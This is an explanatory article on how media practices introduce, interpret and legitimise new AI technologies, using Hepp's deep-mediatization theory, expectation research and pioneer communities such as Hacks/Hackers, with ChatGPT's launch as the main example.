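# The mediatization of innovation: how media practices introduce, interpret and legitimise new AI technologies

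## What the mediatization of innovation means

The mediatization of innovation is the growing tendency of companies, journalists and ordinary users to introduce, interpret and legitimise new technologies through media practices, such as streamed launches, free public trials, news reports and shared posts. Media and communication scholars have used the idea to describe the launch of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022.

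Media practices can introduce, interpret and legitimise an AI technology for someone who has never used it. Suppose a school librarian first learns of ChatGPT when her cousin posts a screenshot of a sonnet it wrote. Introduction means only that she now knows the chatbot exists. In the replies, one person calls it the end of homework and another calls it a toy that makes up facts. Interpretation occurs as she reads these replies and forms a first idea of what the chatbot is for and whom it might hurt. Some months later, the head teacher circulates rules for using chatbots at school. The chatbot gains some legitimacy in her eyes because a respectable institution now seems to permit writing with one.

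These processes don't always happen together. The librarian might know the chatbot's name but think only of cheating. The whole staff might agree that the chatbot is a writing machine but disagree about whether pupils should have it.

### Mediation and mediatization

Mediation refers to communication in general, in which people make meaning together, partly through technical media such as print, cable or software. Mediatization refers to a change over time. *Conceptualizing Mediatization* (Couldry and Hepp, 2013) describes it as the way the overall consequences of many processes of mediation have changed as new kinds of media emerged.

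A reporter who described the first telephones to readers who had never held one was mediating an innovation. The claim that innovation has become mediatized is that society has also changed, either because inventors and firms now plan their work around media in ways they once did not, or because the public meaning of a machine now depends on media more than it used to.

Mediatization changes both the amount and the kind of mediated communication. Such communication has spread to more hours of the day, more places and more social groups. It also matters, as Couldry and Hepp put it, which medium people use for which communication. Both changes matter for AI. A laboratory's technical paper about a language model reaches specialists, but if the laboratory puts a similar model on a free web page with a text box, anyone with a browser can use it and post its output.

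### Where the phrase comes from

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Twitter posts about ChatGPT, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) write that the chatbot's launch "exemplifies the mediatization of innovation". They credit the idea to a 2020 book by the German media scholar Andreas Hepp. They circulated the study as a working paper in July 2025 and published the final version in *Telematics and Informatics* later that year.

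Hepp does not seem to have used the phrase "mediatization of innovation" himself. It does not appear in the opening pages of *Deep Mediatization*, where he defines his main terms, or in any of the seven chapter titles. Nowak-Teter (2020) goes through the book chapter by chapter in *Review of Deep Mediatization* and mentions innovation only to say that it has sped up, one of several trends Hepp describes. Most likely, Rauchfleisch and colleagues applied Hepp's theory to a new subject and supplied the phrase themselves.

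The concept of mediatization can reasonably be applied to innovation. Hepp and the British sociologist Nick Couldry call the present stage "deep mediatization", in which digital media and their data processing help to make almost every area of social life. Hepp argues that technology companies and users bring this about together with journalists and futurologists, who drive it forward by imagining it in advance. Hepp's *From mediatization to deep mediatization* adds pioneer communities, groups that experiment with new media technology and offer their practice as a model of the future. He borrows the expression "acting on media" for such work, which covers attempts to shape media organisations and technologies as well as using them to communicate.

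Hepp, however, writes about media technology and the society around it, whereas Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat innovation as a domain that media change, much as others have treated politics or religion. Väliverronen, in *Mediatisation of science and the rise of promotional culture*, quotes a 2014 list of 21 such domains, including war, tourism, madness and death. Innovation is not on the list, though the list is not presented as complete. The gap is somewhat smaller for chatbots because they are themselves media, so the theory fits ChatGPT better than it would fit a new kind of battery.

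The closest established idea is the mediatisation of science, and research on it gives reason for some caution. Its proponents, as Väliverronen summarises them, hold that the media are now one of the main places where science is justified to the public, and that universities have taken up public relations as a result. Researchers who looked for deeper effects found fewer than the thesis implied. Väliverronen reports that Rödder and Schäfer (2010) found only limited evidence, concentrated in fields such as genetics and medicine and, for genetics, mainly in certain years. Peters and colleagues interviewed the heads of public relations at research institutes and found that media affected how the institutes presented themselves but hardly affected the core of knowledge production. The same doubt applies to innovation, where media may change what firms build or only how they present it.

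Rauchfleisch and colleagues also include the word "increasingly" in their definition, which implies that innovation depends on media more than it once did. The posts they analysed cover about nine weeks after the launch, so they can show how people interpreted one product but not whether that dependence has grown. For the trend, they rely on the historical observation that over two decades launches and public betas (releases of unfinished products that users also test) have become central to how technology firms communicate, with Apple's keynotes as the model. This observation is plausible, but they do not test it with their data.

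### Terms that are easy to confuse

Framing means emphasising some aspects of a subject over others, so that an audience sees one problem, cause or remedy and overlooks the rest. The person who called the chatbot the end of homework framed it as a threat to schools, but someone else could have used the same screenshot to show that the chatbot saves an hour of work.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a desirable or feared future that people expect a technology to bring. Hepp opens *Deep Mediatization* with an example from the news weekly *Der Spiegel*, in which a young woman in 2037 wakes to the voice of an artificial companion and works four hours a day.

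A focusing event is an occurrence, planned or not, that concentrates public attention on an issue. A serious industrial accident can do this, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that a successful product launch can too.

Legitimacy is the general perception that a technology or its maker is proper, useful or simply part of how things are. This adapts the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy for organisations. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, shortened that definition to an organisation's perceived appropriateness to a social system.

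Acceptance is people's willingness to use a technology or to tolerate others using it. Researchers have to measure it separately from awareness, since a person can hear about a chatbot every day and still refuse to use it.

Legitimacy and acceptance are the hardest of these to distinguish, partly because scholars have defined one by the other. Deephouse and colleagues cite a 1985 definition of legitimacy as acceptance, by the public and by elite organisations, of an association's right to exist and go about its business. They use "accepted" for organisations whose place people take for granted. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues describe gaining acceptance for a particular vision of AI as a central goal of many groups in the public debate. This differs from acceptance of a product, which a person might dislike even if they share the vision.

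The librarian may use a chatbot every day because her job now requires it, yet think it improper, while a colleague may think it proper but have no use for it. A survey that measured only use would wrongly count the librarian as a supporter and the colleague as an opponent. Counts of posts or news stories are even less reliable measures of use or approval, because they record attention, and people also give attention to things they detest.

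### Two older pictures of innovation

The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the best-known account of how innovations spread in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation travels through communication channels, over time, among the members of a social system. A few innovators adopt it first, followed by early adopters, the majority and the laggards, so that total adoption traces an S-shaped curve. People adopt an innovation faster when they see a clear advantage over what they have, when it is simple and fits their habits, and when they can try it on a small scale and observe how it worked for others. In Rogers's account, mass media are good at making people aware of an innovation, while conversation with peers does more to persuade them.

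In the basic version, a finished product spreads from maker to user. Rogers later made room for "re-invention", the changes that adopters make as they use a thing, but the product still travels in the same direction. Attention to media complicates this from the first step, because people rarely become aware of a technology without also picking up a way of seeing it. Someone who learns of ChatGPT from a screenshot learns a frame along with the name, so a little persuasion has already taken place. Trying and observing also overlap. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe how millions of people tried the chatbot within days and shared its outputs, both the fluent ones and the amusing or troubling failures, which turned private trials into demonstrations for others. The product also keeps changing. Nowak-Teter reports Hepp's view that digital media exist in a continuous "beta". If that is right,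 late adopters take up something different from what early adopters tried, and a single adoption curve combines people who adopted different things.

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argue that what an artefact is, and whether it works, depends on the meanings that different groups give it. Researchers in this tradition, known as the social construction of technology, identify the "relevant social groups" by looking for people who speak of the artefact in the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups for the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Researchers call disagreement among such groups "interpretive flexibility", and it ends in "closure" when the groups come to see the problem as solved.

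The air tyre is Pinch and Bijker's most instructive case. Its inventor, Dunlop, offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the general public found it ugly and funny, and sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not see vibration as a problem. Then somebody fitted the tyre to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at it until it outpaced its rivals, and soon no serious racer would use anything else. The cyclists and the public now saw the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, though they had not changed their minds about vibration. Pinch and Bijker point out that this outcome was not inevitable, since one could argue that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle, or that a track is a poor test of how a tyre performs on ordinary roads.

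Their account does include media. They note that advertising can shape the meaning a group gives to an artefact, and quote an advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle that promised "almost absolute safety" when engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The maker was trying to end the safety dispute by announcing that it was over. Closer attention to media would add an explanation of how the race influenced people who weren't there. Most of the people who came to accept the air tyre presumably never saw that race, but read or heard about it from others who chose to emphasise speed.

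The mediatization of innovation also involves the unequal reach of the groups that interpret a technology. A company with a launch stage and a large following can reach more people than most other groups can. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later review of the social construction approach, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to account for such structural influences. Media research shares a blind spot with this older approach. If a group counts only once its members have openly given the artefact a meaning, people who say nothing in public are left out, and a study based on posts misses them too.

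### From expectations to acceptance

On this view, the public encounters a new AI system in stages. Companies and enthusiasts raise expectations before there is much to see. A launch concentrates attention, a demonstration offers evidence of what the system can do, and a trial lets people check for themselves, if the company opens access. Journalists and users then work out in public what the system means. Some of their audience come to see it as legitimate, and some come to accept it. The order isn't strict, and stages can overlap. For example, ChatGPT's launch, demonstration and trial took place on the same web page, and users were posting about it within days.

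Drawing public attention to a technology does not guarantee wide discussion of it. OpenAI had already attracted attention with DALL·E, a program that makes images from written descriptions, but far less discussion followed than with ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest this is likely because more occupations depend on text than on images, readers find machine-written text harder to recognise, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT an established company's endorsement. They do not test these explanations, but the first two concern what the technology does and how it fits people's work, which staging could not have provided.

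Demonstrations raise a similar difficulty. *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* argues that competitions, demonstrations and product launches have long served to legitimise new machines, and that the meaning of "intelligence" keeps changing to suit the latest one. This argument concerns the role of such events in the history of computing, so researchers still have to study a given audience to learn whether it was convinced, amused or alarmed. Even a convincing demonstration may persuade only some groups. The race won over the cyclists and the public, while the engineers came to accept the air tyre in another way. Legitimacy does not guarantee acceptance either, since the librarian may go on writing her own letters even if the head teacher's rules make the chatbot a proper tool for the whole school.

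## Hepp's theory of deep mediatization

Andreas Hepp's theory of deep mediatization offers a vocabulary for describing who communicates with whom about a new technology and through which media. This is useful for studying a product launch, although Hepp, who works at the University of Bremen, did not design the theory for that purpose. The theory also makes some broad claims about why such communication now spreads and changes so quickly. Other media scholars have disputed these claims since 2014, and their objections also apply to any account of the mediatization of innovation.

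### Media logic and everyday communication

Scholars of mediatization fall roughly into an institutional and a social-constructivist tradition. The Danish scholar Stig Hjarvard, a leading institutionalist, describes the media as an institution with its own way of working, like politics or religion. Other institutions adapt to its "media logic", a term from the American sociologists David Altheide and Robert Snow for the rules, formats and rhythms by which media select and present things. For instance, a minister who wants to appear on the evening news gives a short speech in the early afternoon, in front of something worth filming. Once the ministry begins to plan its policies around such appearances, an institutionalist would call its politics mediatized.

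The German scholar Friedrich Krotz, like Couldry and Hepp, belongs to the social-constructivist tradition. They start from the idea that people make much of their social world by communicating, so a change in how they communicate also changes that world. A family whose members move to different cities may stay a family largely through a group chat, which makes it somewhat different from a family that meets every Sunday, though no broadcaster or newspaper has imposed the change. Deacon and Stanyer (2014), in *Mediatization*, contrast "big" media organisations, which pull others towards them, with "small" media, which spread outwards through daily life.

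The two traditions also date the process differently. Hjarvard places it in media-saturated Western societies of the last few decades, while Krotz finds the potential for it in the earliest human use of media. Hepp, Hjarvard and Lundby (2015), in another article titled *Mediatization*, admit that this gap looks large and unresolved. They attribute it partly to the fact that Hjarvard studies relations between institutions while Krotz studies communication itself.

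Hepp describes the influence of media as a "moulding force". A medium makes some ways of communicating easier and others harder, but people built the medium and keep finding new uses for it. For example, ChatGPT's web page has a text box for typed requests, but users found out for themselves that the results were worth posting. Hepp rejects the idea of a single media logic for three reasons. There are now too many kinds of media for one logic to cover, because a television bulletin, a search engine and a private message reward quite different behaviour. The idea also implies that media have the power to organise what people do. Finally, digital media have spread so far into schools, churches and offices that it makes little sense to treat them as a separate area whose logic enters the others.

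The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Hjarvard also thinks mediatization depends on people in other institutions using the media for their own purposes, so his minister isn't simply reacting to the evening news.

### What "deep" adds

Krotz calls mediatization a metaprocess, a very long and broad change made up of many smaller ones, like globalisation or individualisation. Researchers cannot observe globalisation directly, but they can observe a factory moving abroad or a family phoning relatives overseas, and argue that the two belong together. Hepp likewise treats mediatization as a construct that rests partly on evidence but cannot be verified as a whole. Researchers can use it to decide which kinds of change to look for, but not to predict what they will find. For example, a company that starts to stream its launches fits the metaprocess, but one that stops would hardly refute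 it.

Hepp describes mediatization as happening in waves rather than steadily. The printing press began the first, electricity later brought radio and television, and digitalisation is the latest. Each wave changed the whole set of available media, including the old ones. Television, for instance, is now digital too. Some people resist by refusing to be reachable at all hours, and some employers introduce email-free holidays. Hepp regards these as temporary retreats that help people manage a life full of media.

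The word "deep" refers to the digital wave and has two meanings. First, people now depend on technical media for basic parts of social life, such as a friendship or a school lesson. Second, these media collect data while they carry messages, and software processes the data in ways that affect what people see next. The maker of a chatbot can keep a record of every request, whereas a television broadcaster in 1970 could show a new machine to millions of viewers but could not record how each of them reacted.

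### The five trends

Hepp and his collaborators name five trends in today's media: differentiation, connectivity, omnipresence, datafication and a rapid pace of innovation. They offer these as preliminary interpretations. They expect the trends to have contradictory effects and leave open whether other trends will replace them.

Differentiation means that people have more media, with more functions, than they used to. Many different devices and services have appeared, most of them running on software, although some observers once expected the computer to replace all other media. News of a launch may therefore reach people as a company's stream, a newspaper article, a video review or a joke in a workplace chat, and each carries a different version of it.

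Connectivity refers to the links between these media, mostly through the internet. For example, someone can post a screenshot of a ChatGPT sonnet on a social network, and a news story can then reproduce it. Hepp's group warns that technical connection does not guarantee social connection. A million people can receive the same screenshot without discussing it.

Media have also become omnipresent. People now use them during walks, meals and meetings, which once involved little media use. They can reach others at almost any time and come to expect quick responses. At a launch, users may comment while the presenter is still speaking, and the company may feel obliged to answer a complaint the same afternoon.

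Datafication is the representation of social life in computerised data. When people use digital media, they leave traces that companies can detach from the original conversation and use for other purposes. A post about a chatbot, written as a remark to friends, can become a data point in a marketing report, a recommendation system or an academic study of public opinion.

The pace of innovation bears most directly on launches. Hepp and his collaborators use the term to mean that the time between more or less fundamental media innovations has shortened over recent decades, at least as many users perceive it. People feel pressure to keep up, and some may eventually find that they can't. Those who find it easy to adjust gain power over those who don't, whether in a family, a group of friends or an argument about regulation. Hepp's group contrasts homeless people, whom these developments can exclude,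 with enthusiasts who use digital devices to track their own bodies and who gain standing from their openness to new things.

Hepp and his collaborators warn against overstating this trend. They distinguish key innovations from improvements to existing products. Much of the apparent acceleration, they suggest, consists of minor improvements that firms present as ground-breaking, partly for marketing reasons. They give the example of the latest phone and tablet software, which runs only on the newest models. The owner of a three-year-old phone may feel left behind by a very small change. Livingstone and Lunt (2014), in a handbook chapter also titled *Mediatization*, add that so many technologies and services have appeared that calling each one "new" no longer helps. The label also hides the fact that established media keep changing.

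Using this trend to explain launches therefore risks circular reasoning. If innovation seems fast partly because firms keep staging launches, its apparent speed cannot also explain why launches have become important. A researcher would need a measure of technical change independent of publicity, such as the range of tasks that successive models complete on the same test. For language models, such a measure would often show large changes, so the perception of speed may be better founded here than it was for tablets. But a company can stage much the same event for a key innovation as for a minor update, so the audience cannot tell from the event alone which it is.

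### Communicative figurations

The trends describe media across a whole society, so they don't show what happens when people in a particular school or newsroom start using a chatbot. To study such cases, Hepp borrows the concept of a figuration from the German sociologist Norbert Elias. A figuration is a network of people who depend on one another and sustain the network through what they do, as in a family or a political party. Elias wanted to avoid treating society as separate from the individuals in it. He could say little about digital media, so Hepp and his collaborators added them to the concept.

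They distinguish three scales of available media. The media environment is everything available in a society at a given time. A media ensemble is the part of it that a particular group or organisation uses, and a media repertoire is one individual's selection. For the librarian who first saw ChatGPT in her cousin's post, the chatbot was part of the media environment from the day OpenAI released it. Her school's ensemble consisted of email, a learning platform and a noticeboard until staff and pupils began to use the chatbot too. Her own repertoire might include a social network, the radio and the library catalogue, and she could leave the chatbot out even after the school had taken it up.

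A communicative figuration has three features. The first is a constellation of actors, which consists of the people and organisations involved and their relations to one another. The second is a frame of relevance, the shared concern or topic that guides their communication. The third is a set of characteristic communicative practices, which the actors carry out with a certain media ensemble. In a family, the actors are the relatives, the frame of relevance is roughly their life together, and the practices may include calling on Sundays and exchanging photographs.

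A frame of relevance differs from the framing of a news story. Some people may frame ChatGPT as a threat and others as a help, but they share a frame of relevance if they are all arguing about what it will change.

Figurations also overlap, and an organisation that is itself a figuration can act as a single participant in a larger one. Elias used the concept to study balances of power, and Hepp's group expects most figurations to involve inequality and conflict. A good description should therefore include who depends on whom.

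### ChatGPT's launch as a figuration

The actors around ChatGPT in December 2022 included OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, the people who tried the chatbot, reporters, teachers and the companies whose platforms carried screenshots of it. OpenAI could alter the chatbot or close it, and it had access to far more conversations than any user, who saw only her own and whatever others chose to post. But OpenAI depended on its users, because their posts showed a wide public what the chatbot could do.

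Their frame of relevance was what the chatbot could do and what it would change. It brought a programmer's post about code and a teacher's post about essays into one discussion, though the two might never have read each other's posts before. The practices included typing requests, saving the answers as images, posting them with a comment and replying to other people's examples. Reporters tried the chatbot themselves and looked at what users had found. The media ensemble included Twitter, news sites, private messages and the chatbot's own page.

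The librarian's school is a separate figuration with a different frame of relevance, teaching and fair marking. Pupils may bring the chatbot into this figuration before the head teacher has heard of it. When the head teacher circulates rules, the practices change again, perhaps from secret use at home to open use in class. If a local reporter then writes about the rules, the school becomes an actor in the wider discussion of ChatGPT, and other schools may copy it.

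This description helps an analyst notice relations that a count of posts would miss, such as OpenAI's dependence on its users, and compare the school with, say, a law firm that encountered the same chatbot in the same month. However, the three features don't determine where the figuration ends, so the analyst has to decide. One researcher might include the makers of the chips that ran ChatGPT, while another might include only people who discussed it in public.

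### How use changes the product

Hepp describes the transformation of society under deep mediatization as recursive. He and Couldry took the word from logic and computer science, where a recursive procedure operates on its own output. In social life, people's use of a medium produces data that then help to change the medium they keep using.

Suppose many people ask a chatbot for recipes and complain that the quantities are wrong. If its terms allow, the service stores these exchanges, and engineers look for patterns across them and use some of the results to adjust the next version. As the recipes improve, more people ask for them, and some begin to ask for a week's shopping list as well, which gives the engineers new data. Makers of older media also received feedback, through ratings and letters, but broadcasters had to measure their audience separately, whereas people produce the measurements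 for a chatbot by using it.

As a result, public opinion about a new system can be out of date. Users may share a screenshot of an embarrassing answer, and reporters may repeat it. The screenshot continues to circulate after the company corrects the fault, so people may go on judging a version of the product that no longer exists. People may also keep thinking well of a popular product after the company has made it worse.

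Recursion describes one way that people's use of a product can affect it, but people at the company still choose which data to use and what counts as an improvement. They could use the same records to reduce errors or to lengthen sessions, and the concept can't predict which aim they will choose.

### When the product communicates

Because ChatGPT is itself a medium, someone who wants to know what it is can ask it.

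Hepp and his co-authors therefore extended the theory to "communicative AI". The term comes from Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis, who applied it to technologies that carry out communication tasks people used to do. In *Necessary Entanglements*, Hepp and Couldry (2023) find this definition too general because it might include video-editing software. In Hepp's definition, communicative AI automates something for the purpose of communication, depends on digital infrastructure and is entangled with human practices.

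Hepp and Couldry's concept of entanglement extends beyond one person's exchange with one machine. Chatbots build their answers from traces that huge numbers of people have left online, so each conversation draws on the past communication of people who take no part in it. The output also spreads beyond the conversation. They give the example of social bots, automated accounts that can push a topic into a trending list, where journalists notice it and may change their coverage.

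In *ChatGPT, LaMDA, and the hype around communicative AI*, Hepp, Loosen and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to study communication across society, beyond exchanges between a human and a machine. They call a group or organisation in which people and communicative AI work together a "hybrid figuration", a concept Hepp and his co-authors had introduced in a German article in 2022. Their example is a newsroom that automates some of its news. Its journalists still distinguish their human colleagues from the software, but outsiders see the newsroom acting as one body, and it can act differently from a newsroom without automation. Hepp attributes "hybrid agency" to the newsroom as a whole and no separate agency to the software.

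The Russian sociologist Evgeniya Nim (2025) questions whether this is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Communication*, Nim points out that hybrid agency applies only to collectives, so a woman who discusses her marriage with a chatbot every evening does not form a figuration with it. Hepp considers the study of such pairs a dead end and prefers wider settings, such as families with young children who use smart speakers. But Nim argues that the pair is never really alone, because a company built and runs the chatbot, and its role as therapist or lover comes from existing social institutions. Researchers can therefore look for the norms of human communities inside the product as well as around it.

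A study that begins with a single figuration, such as a family or firm, will also miss much of how people use a multipurpose product. People on the Chinese platform WeChat shop, work, date and deal with the state in one application, switching constantly between figurations, and ChatGPT can change roles several times within one session. Nim therefore suggests that researchers might also begin with a technology, an event or a public discourse and treat figurations as its changing surroundings. This approach suits the study of launches particularly well, because a launch passes through many figurations at once.

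Nim also defends a version of media logic. Even the developers of an AI system cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers, so users make up their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. A user might decide, for example, that a chatbot tries harder for people who say "please", and tell others to say it too. The theory may be false and still change how thousands of people write their requests. So a logic of the machine can guide behaviour even if it exists only in people's heads. This is a fair defence, since Hepp mainly objected to the idea of a single logic that belongs to the media themselves.

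Hepp has also widened the theory. In *Approaching digital futures* (Hepp, 2025), he argues that researchers have mostly studied the consequences of established media and should also study how media emerge. This means taking seriously "digital futures", which are imagined futures in which digital media help to hold society together and drive its changes. People act with possible futures in mind, so these imagined futures can affect what they build and buy. Research on an AI system would therefore have to begin well before its launch. ZeMKI (2026), the Bremen research centre that Hepp heads, reports that he has since contrasted the "loud futuring" of large technology companies with the "quiet futuring" of other groups concerned with AI.

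### The dispute over mediatization

Deacon and Stanyer asked in the subtitle of their article whether mediatization was a key concept or a "conceptual bandwagon". They searched 14 leading journals from 2002 to 2012 and found 93 articles that used the word. Of these, 81 per cent mentioned it only in passing, and they judged that 75 of the articles would make just as much sense without it.

Hepp and colleagues replied that a search for "globalization" would produce a similar result, and that critics should test a theory where it is strongest. Both sides accept that many authors use "mediatization" loosely. The count cannot show that the theory is wrong, and the period it covers ends before Hepp published his main work on deep mediatization.

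The objection about causes is more serious. Deacon and Stanyer argue that scholars of mediatization tend to treat media as powerful enough to change society by themselves, when media may have an effect only in combination with other conditions. They also think these scholars expect too narrow a range of responses, since a government may bypass, regulate or censor the media as well as adapt to them. Hepp and colleagues reply by distinguishing "media-centric" research, which gives a one-sided account, from "media-centered" research, which concentrates on media while allowing for other forces. They agree that economic, legal and political factors matter. On this more modest view, ChatGPT may have needed its free web page to spread rapidly, but the page would have had little effect if the answers had been useless.

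Deacon and Stanyer also found little research on change over time. Of the 13 articles with original empirical work, seven examined a single period, and only one compared many points over a long span. In that study, Hans Mathias Kepplinger examined German politics from 1951 to 1995 and found that some indicators of mediatization rose while others did not. A later study of Danish and German election coverage found evidence of mediatization on three of five measures, though it appeared to have stalled since the 1990s. Deacon and Stanyer add that media influence on war is older than many scholars suppose. After German bombers destroyed the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937, stories by reporters who happened to be nearby set off an international propaganda battle.

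Hepp and colleagues agree that the field needs more history, though they say much of it already exists in languages other than English. They also defend studies of a single period. Few records survive of people's everyday media habits, so researchers may have to compare generations or ask people to recall how their habits changed. Moments when people first take up a medium, such as ChatGPT's first weeks, also deserve study in their own right.

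The two sides came closest to a real test when they discussed what mediatization is not. Deacon and Stanyer follow the political scientist Giovanni Sartori in arguing that a useful concept must exclude something. Hepp and colleagues had mentioned that Americans used the early telephone to keep up existing family ties, but said this was not simply a case of non-mediatization. In their rejoinder, *‘Mediatization and’ or ‘Mediatization of’?*, Deacon and Stanyer object that both change and the absence of change now seem to confirm the thesis, so that it "has no outside".

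The objection is strong but not quite decisive. Hepp and colleagues also allow that a group can take up a medium without being transformed by it, and researchers could count such cases as limits to mediatization. An example in innovation would be a firm that streams its launches but designs, tests and sells its products exactly as before.

The rejoinder also distinguishes research on "mediatization and" an area of life, which leaves open how the two are related, from research on the "mediatization of" that area, which assumes that media have changed it. "Mediatization of innovation" belongs to the second group, so researchers who use the phrase should provide evidence that innovation has changed.

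Lunt and Livingstone (2016), in *Is ‘mediatization’ the new paradigm for our field?*, think it is too early to dismiss mediatization, but say that calling it a metaprocess would require a well-evidenced history covering centuries. Corner (2018), in *Mediatization*, still saw unanswered questions about the term's status and originality.

Political economists also complain that mediatization research neglects ownership and profit. Hepp has responded by giving corporations and state agencies, alongside pioneer communities, a central place in his account of how deep mediatization came about. Hepp and Couldry also discuss "data colonialism", Couldry and Ulises Mejias's term for the large-scale appropriation of human life as data. These additions answer the charge of neglect, but they don't turn the three features of a figuration into an economic analysis. For example, a researcher can list Microsoft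 among the actors around ChatGPT without learning what it paid or what it expected in return.

### Explaining a particular launch

Hepp's five trends cannot explain why people discussed ChatGPT so much more than DALL·E, because the trends were present in both cases. Both systems appeared in much the same media environment, with the same platforms, the same connected phones and the same habit of posting screenshots. The trends do help to explain why any launch can now spread from a web page to a newsroom and a school within days.

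Comparing figurations could explain more. A researcher could look at who posted about each product and what they did with it, then check whether text attracted people from more occupations than images did. The explanation would come from those findings about people's work and interests, which the theory helped the researcher to look for.

The theory is weakest on what the people behind a launch intended. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT came to be hyped, takes up the research agenda on communicative AI but also examines the actors who started and steered the hype, and their intentions. A description of the figuration can place OpenAI at its centre, but only evidence from the company's decisions can establish whether its staff planned the reaction or were surprised by it.

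## How companies and pioneer groups build expectations

Companies and enthusiasts usually tell the public what a new technology will do before many people can try it. Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how such promises affect the technology. They argue that a promise can change what engineers build, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente (2006) brought much of this research together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. In their account, expectations help people coordinate before there is any product. A laboratory that predicts a useful machine can attract researchers, partners and money years before the machine exists. Its prediction also suggests what others should do in the meantime, such as train staff, draft rules or start a competing project.

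Van Lente describes how a promise gradually becomes an obligation. Suppose an engineer at a small company says that a chatbot could mark school essays. At first this is only an opinion. Then an investor pays for a year's work on it, and the engineers have to deliver. A rival hears of the project and starts its own because it doesn't want to be the only firm without one. If the first version marks badly, the engineers are more likely to ask for better data than to give up the aim. Several companies may end up building essay markers even though no teacher asked for them.

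Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that came true partly because people worked to meet it. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year, a pace he later reduced to every two years. Chip makers planned their work around this rate and assumed that their rivals were doing the same, so a firm that fell behind risked losing customers. Shared expectations alone would not have been enough, because the doubling also had to be physically possible. Governments and scientists have shared an expectation of fusion power since before Moore made his prediction, but there is still no commercial fusion plant.

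Borup and colleagues also discuss how people in a laboratory tend to see more of the research's uncertainties than those who fund the work or hope to use it. A promise can therefore sound more certain in a ministry than it did in the laboratory where it began. AI fits this pattern only partly, since some of the boldest forecasts come from people who run the laboratories.

### The hype cycle

Many people picture the rise and fall of expectations as a "hype cycle", a curve that the consulting firm Gartner draws for new technologies. Expectations climb steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gently to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. In *Ask Me Anything*, Jascha Bareis cites Rip's (2006) objection that the curve is a folk theory without any empirical basis.

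The objection matters to anyone who uses the curve to decide when to buy or invest. A technology in the trough may be about to recover or may be finished, and the shape of the curve doesn't show which. The curve also has a single line for everyone, although investors may be losing interest in a product just as teachers begin to worry about it. Even as a folk theory, it can still affect events, because managers who expect a trough may put off purchases and so help to cause it.

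### Pioneer communities

Some people who raise expectations have little to sell. *Pioneer Communities* (Hepp, 2016) describes three groups whose members choose to join, experiment with digital technology and believe they are at the forefront of a society-wide change.

Members of the Maker movement build things with tools such as 3D printers and cheap circuit boards. The movement took shape around 2005, when *Make:* magazine appeared. In a 2012 book, Chris Anderson, a former editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, promised the movement a new industrial revolution. Quantified Self, which two *Wired* journalists started as a website in 2007, is for people who measure their own bodies and habits in detail. Hacks/Hackers has brought together journalists ("hacks") and programmers ("hackers") since 2009. All three have roots in the San Francisco Bay Area. In each, a small "organisational elite"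 runs the publications and larger events, while local groups hold their own meetings.

Hepp calls pioneer groups intermediaries between the people who develop a technology and those who take it up. Quantified Self's conferences, for example, bring the makers of measuring devices together with enthusiastic users. Journalists then write about these users, and readers who would never attend a conference learn that a person can record every night's sleep.

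Hepp thinks the members of Quantified Self create a "horizon of possibility" that other people can use to orient themselves. He doesn't think the practice spreads the way Everett Rogers described, from innovators to early adopters and on to the majority. Most people don't measure themselves as extensively as the members do, and he doesn't expect them to start. But someone who counts steps on a phone may have picked up the idea that numbers lead to better health without copying anything else the pioneers do. A researcher who looked only for people with the same habits would find very few and might conclude that the movement had failed. The company that made the phone was advertising much the same idea, though, so it is hard to say how much of this influence came from the pioneers.

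Pioneer groups also can't control what future others expect from their practices. Members of Quantified Self considered self-measurement empowering, but German and British newspapers often used the movement to warn of a future in which insurers reward people for constant monitoring.

Hepp has since added a life cycle to the theory. According to ZeMKI's *New article by Andreas Hepp in New Media & Society* (2025), a pioneer community forms out of older movements, attracts media attention at its peak and then disperses as its experiments become part of everyday life.

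### AI in the Hacks/Hackers newsletter

Hacks/Hackers peaked in 2019, when it had 123 local groups and 75,000 registered members and was already turning towards AI. In *Curating AI Into Being*, Hepp (2026) traces this turn through eight interviews with leading members in Germany, Britain and the United States, 330 newsletters from January 2017 to December 2024, and observations of three meetings. He first counted how often certain groups of words appeared in the newsletters, then closely read the passages on AI and automation.

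He finds that the newsletter came to present AI as the future of journalism in three steps. In the first, which lasted until the end of 2018, it introduced AI as a trend. Only 10 to 20 per cent of issues mentioned AI, often in a reading tip or a line about a local group's experiment.

From 2019, about half of the newsletter's issues covered AI, and their examples made the idea more concrete. Few of the examples came from established newsrooms. A data scientist automated both an Instagram account about New York and its requests to restaurants for free meals, and most of the requests succeeded. A student used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to write a blog under a false name. Alongside these unusual examples, the newsletter recommended work from the London School of Economics and other respected institutions, which made AI look like part of a general trend.

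The last step was normalisation. AI appeared in nearly 68 per cent of issues in 2023 and in every issue in 2024. More of the examples came from the centre of the news industry. Some items criticised OpenAI or favoured open-source models, but these also rested on the assumption that AI would be central to journalism.

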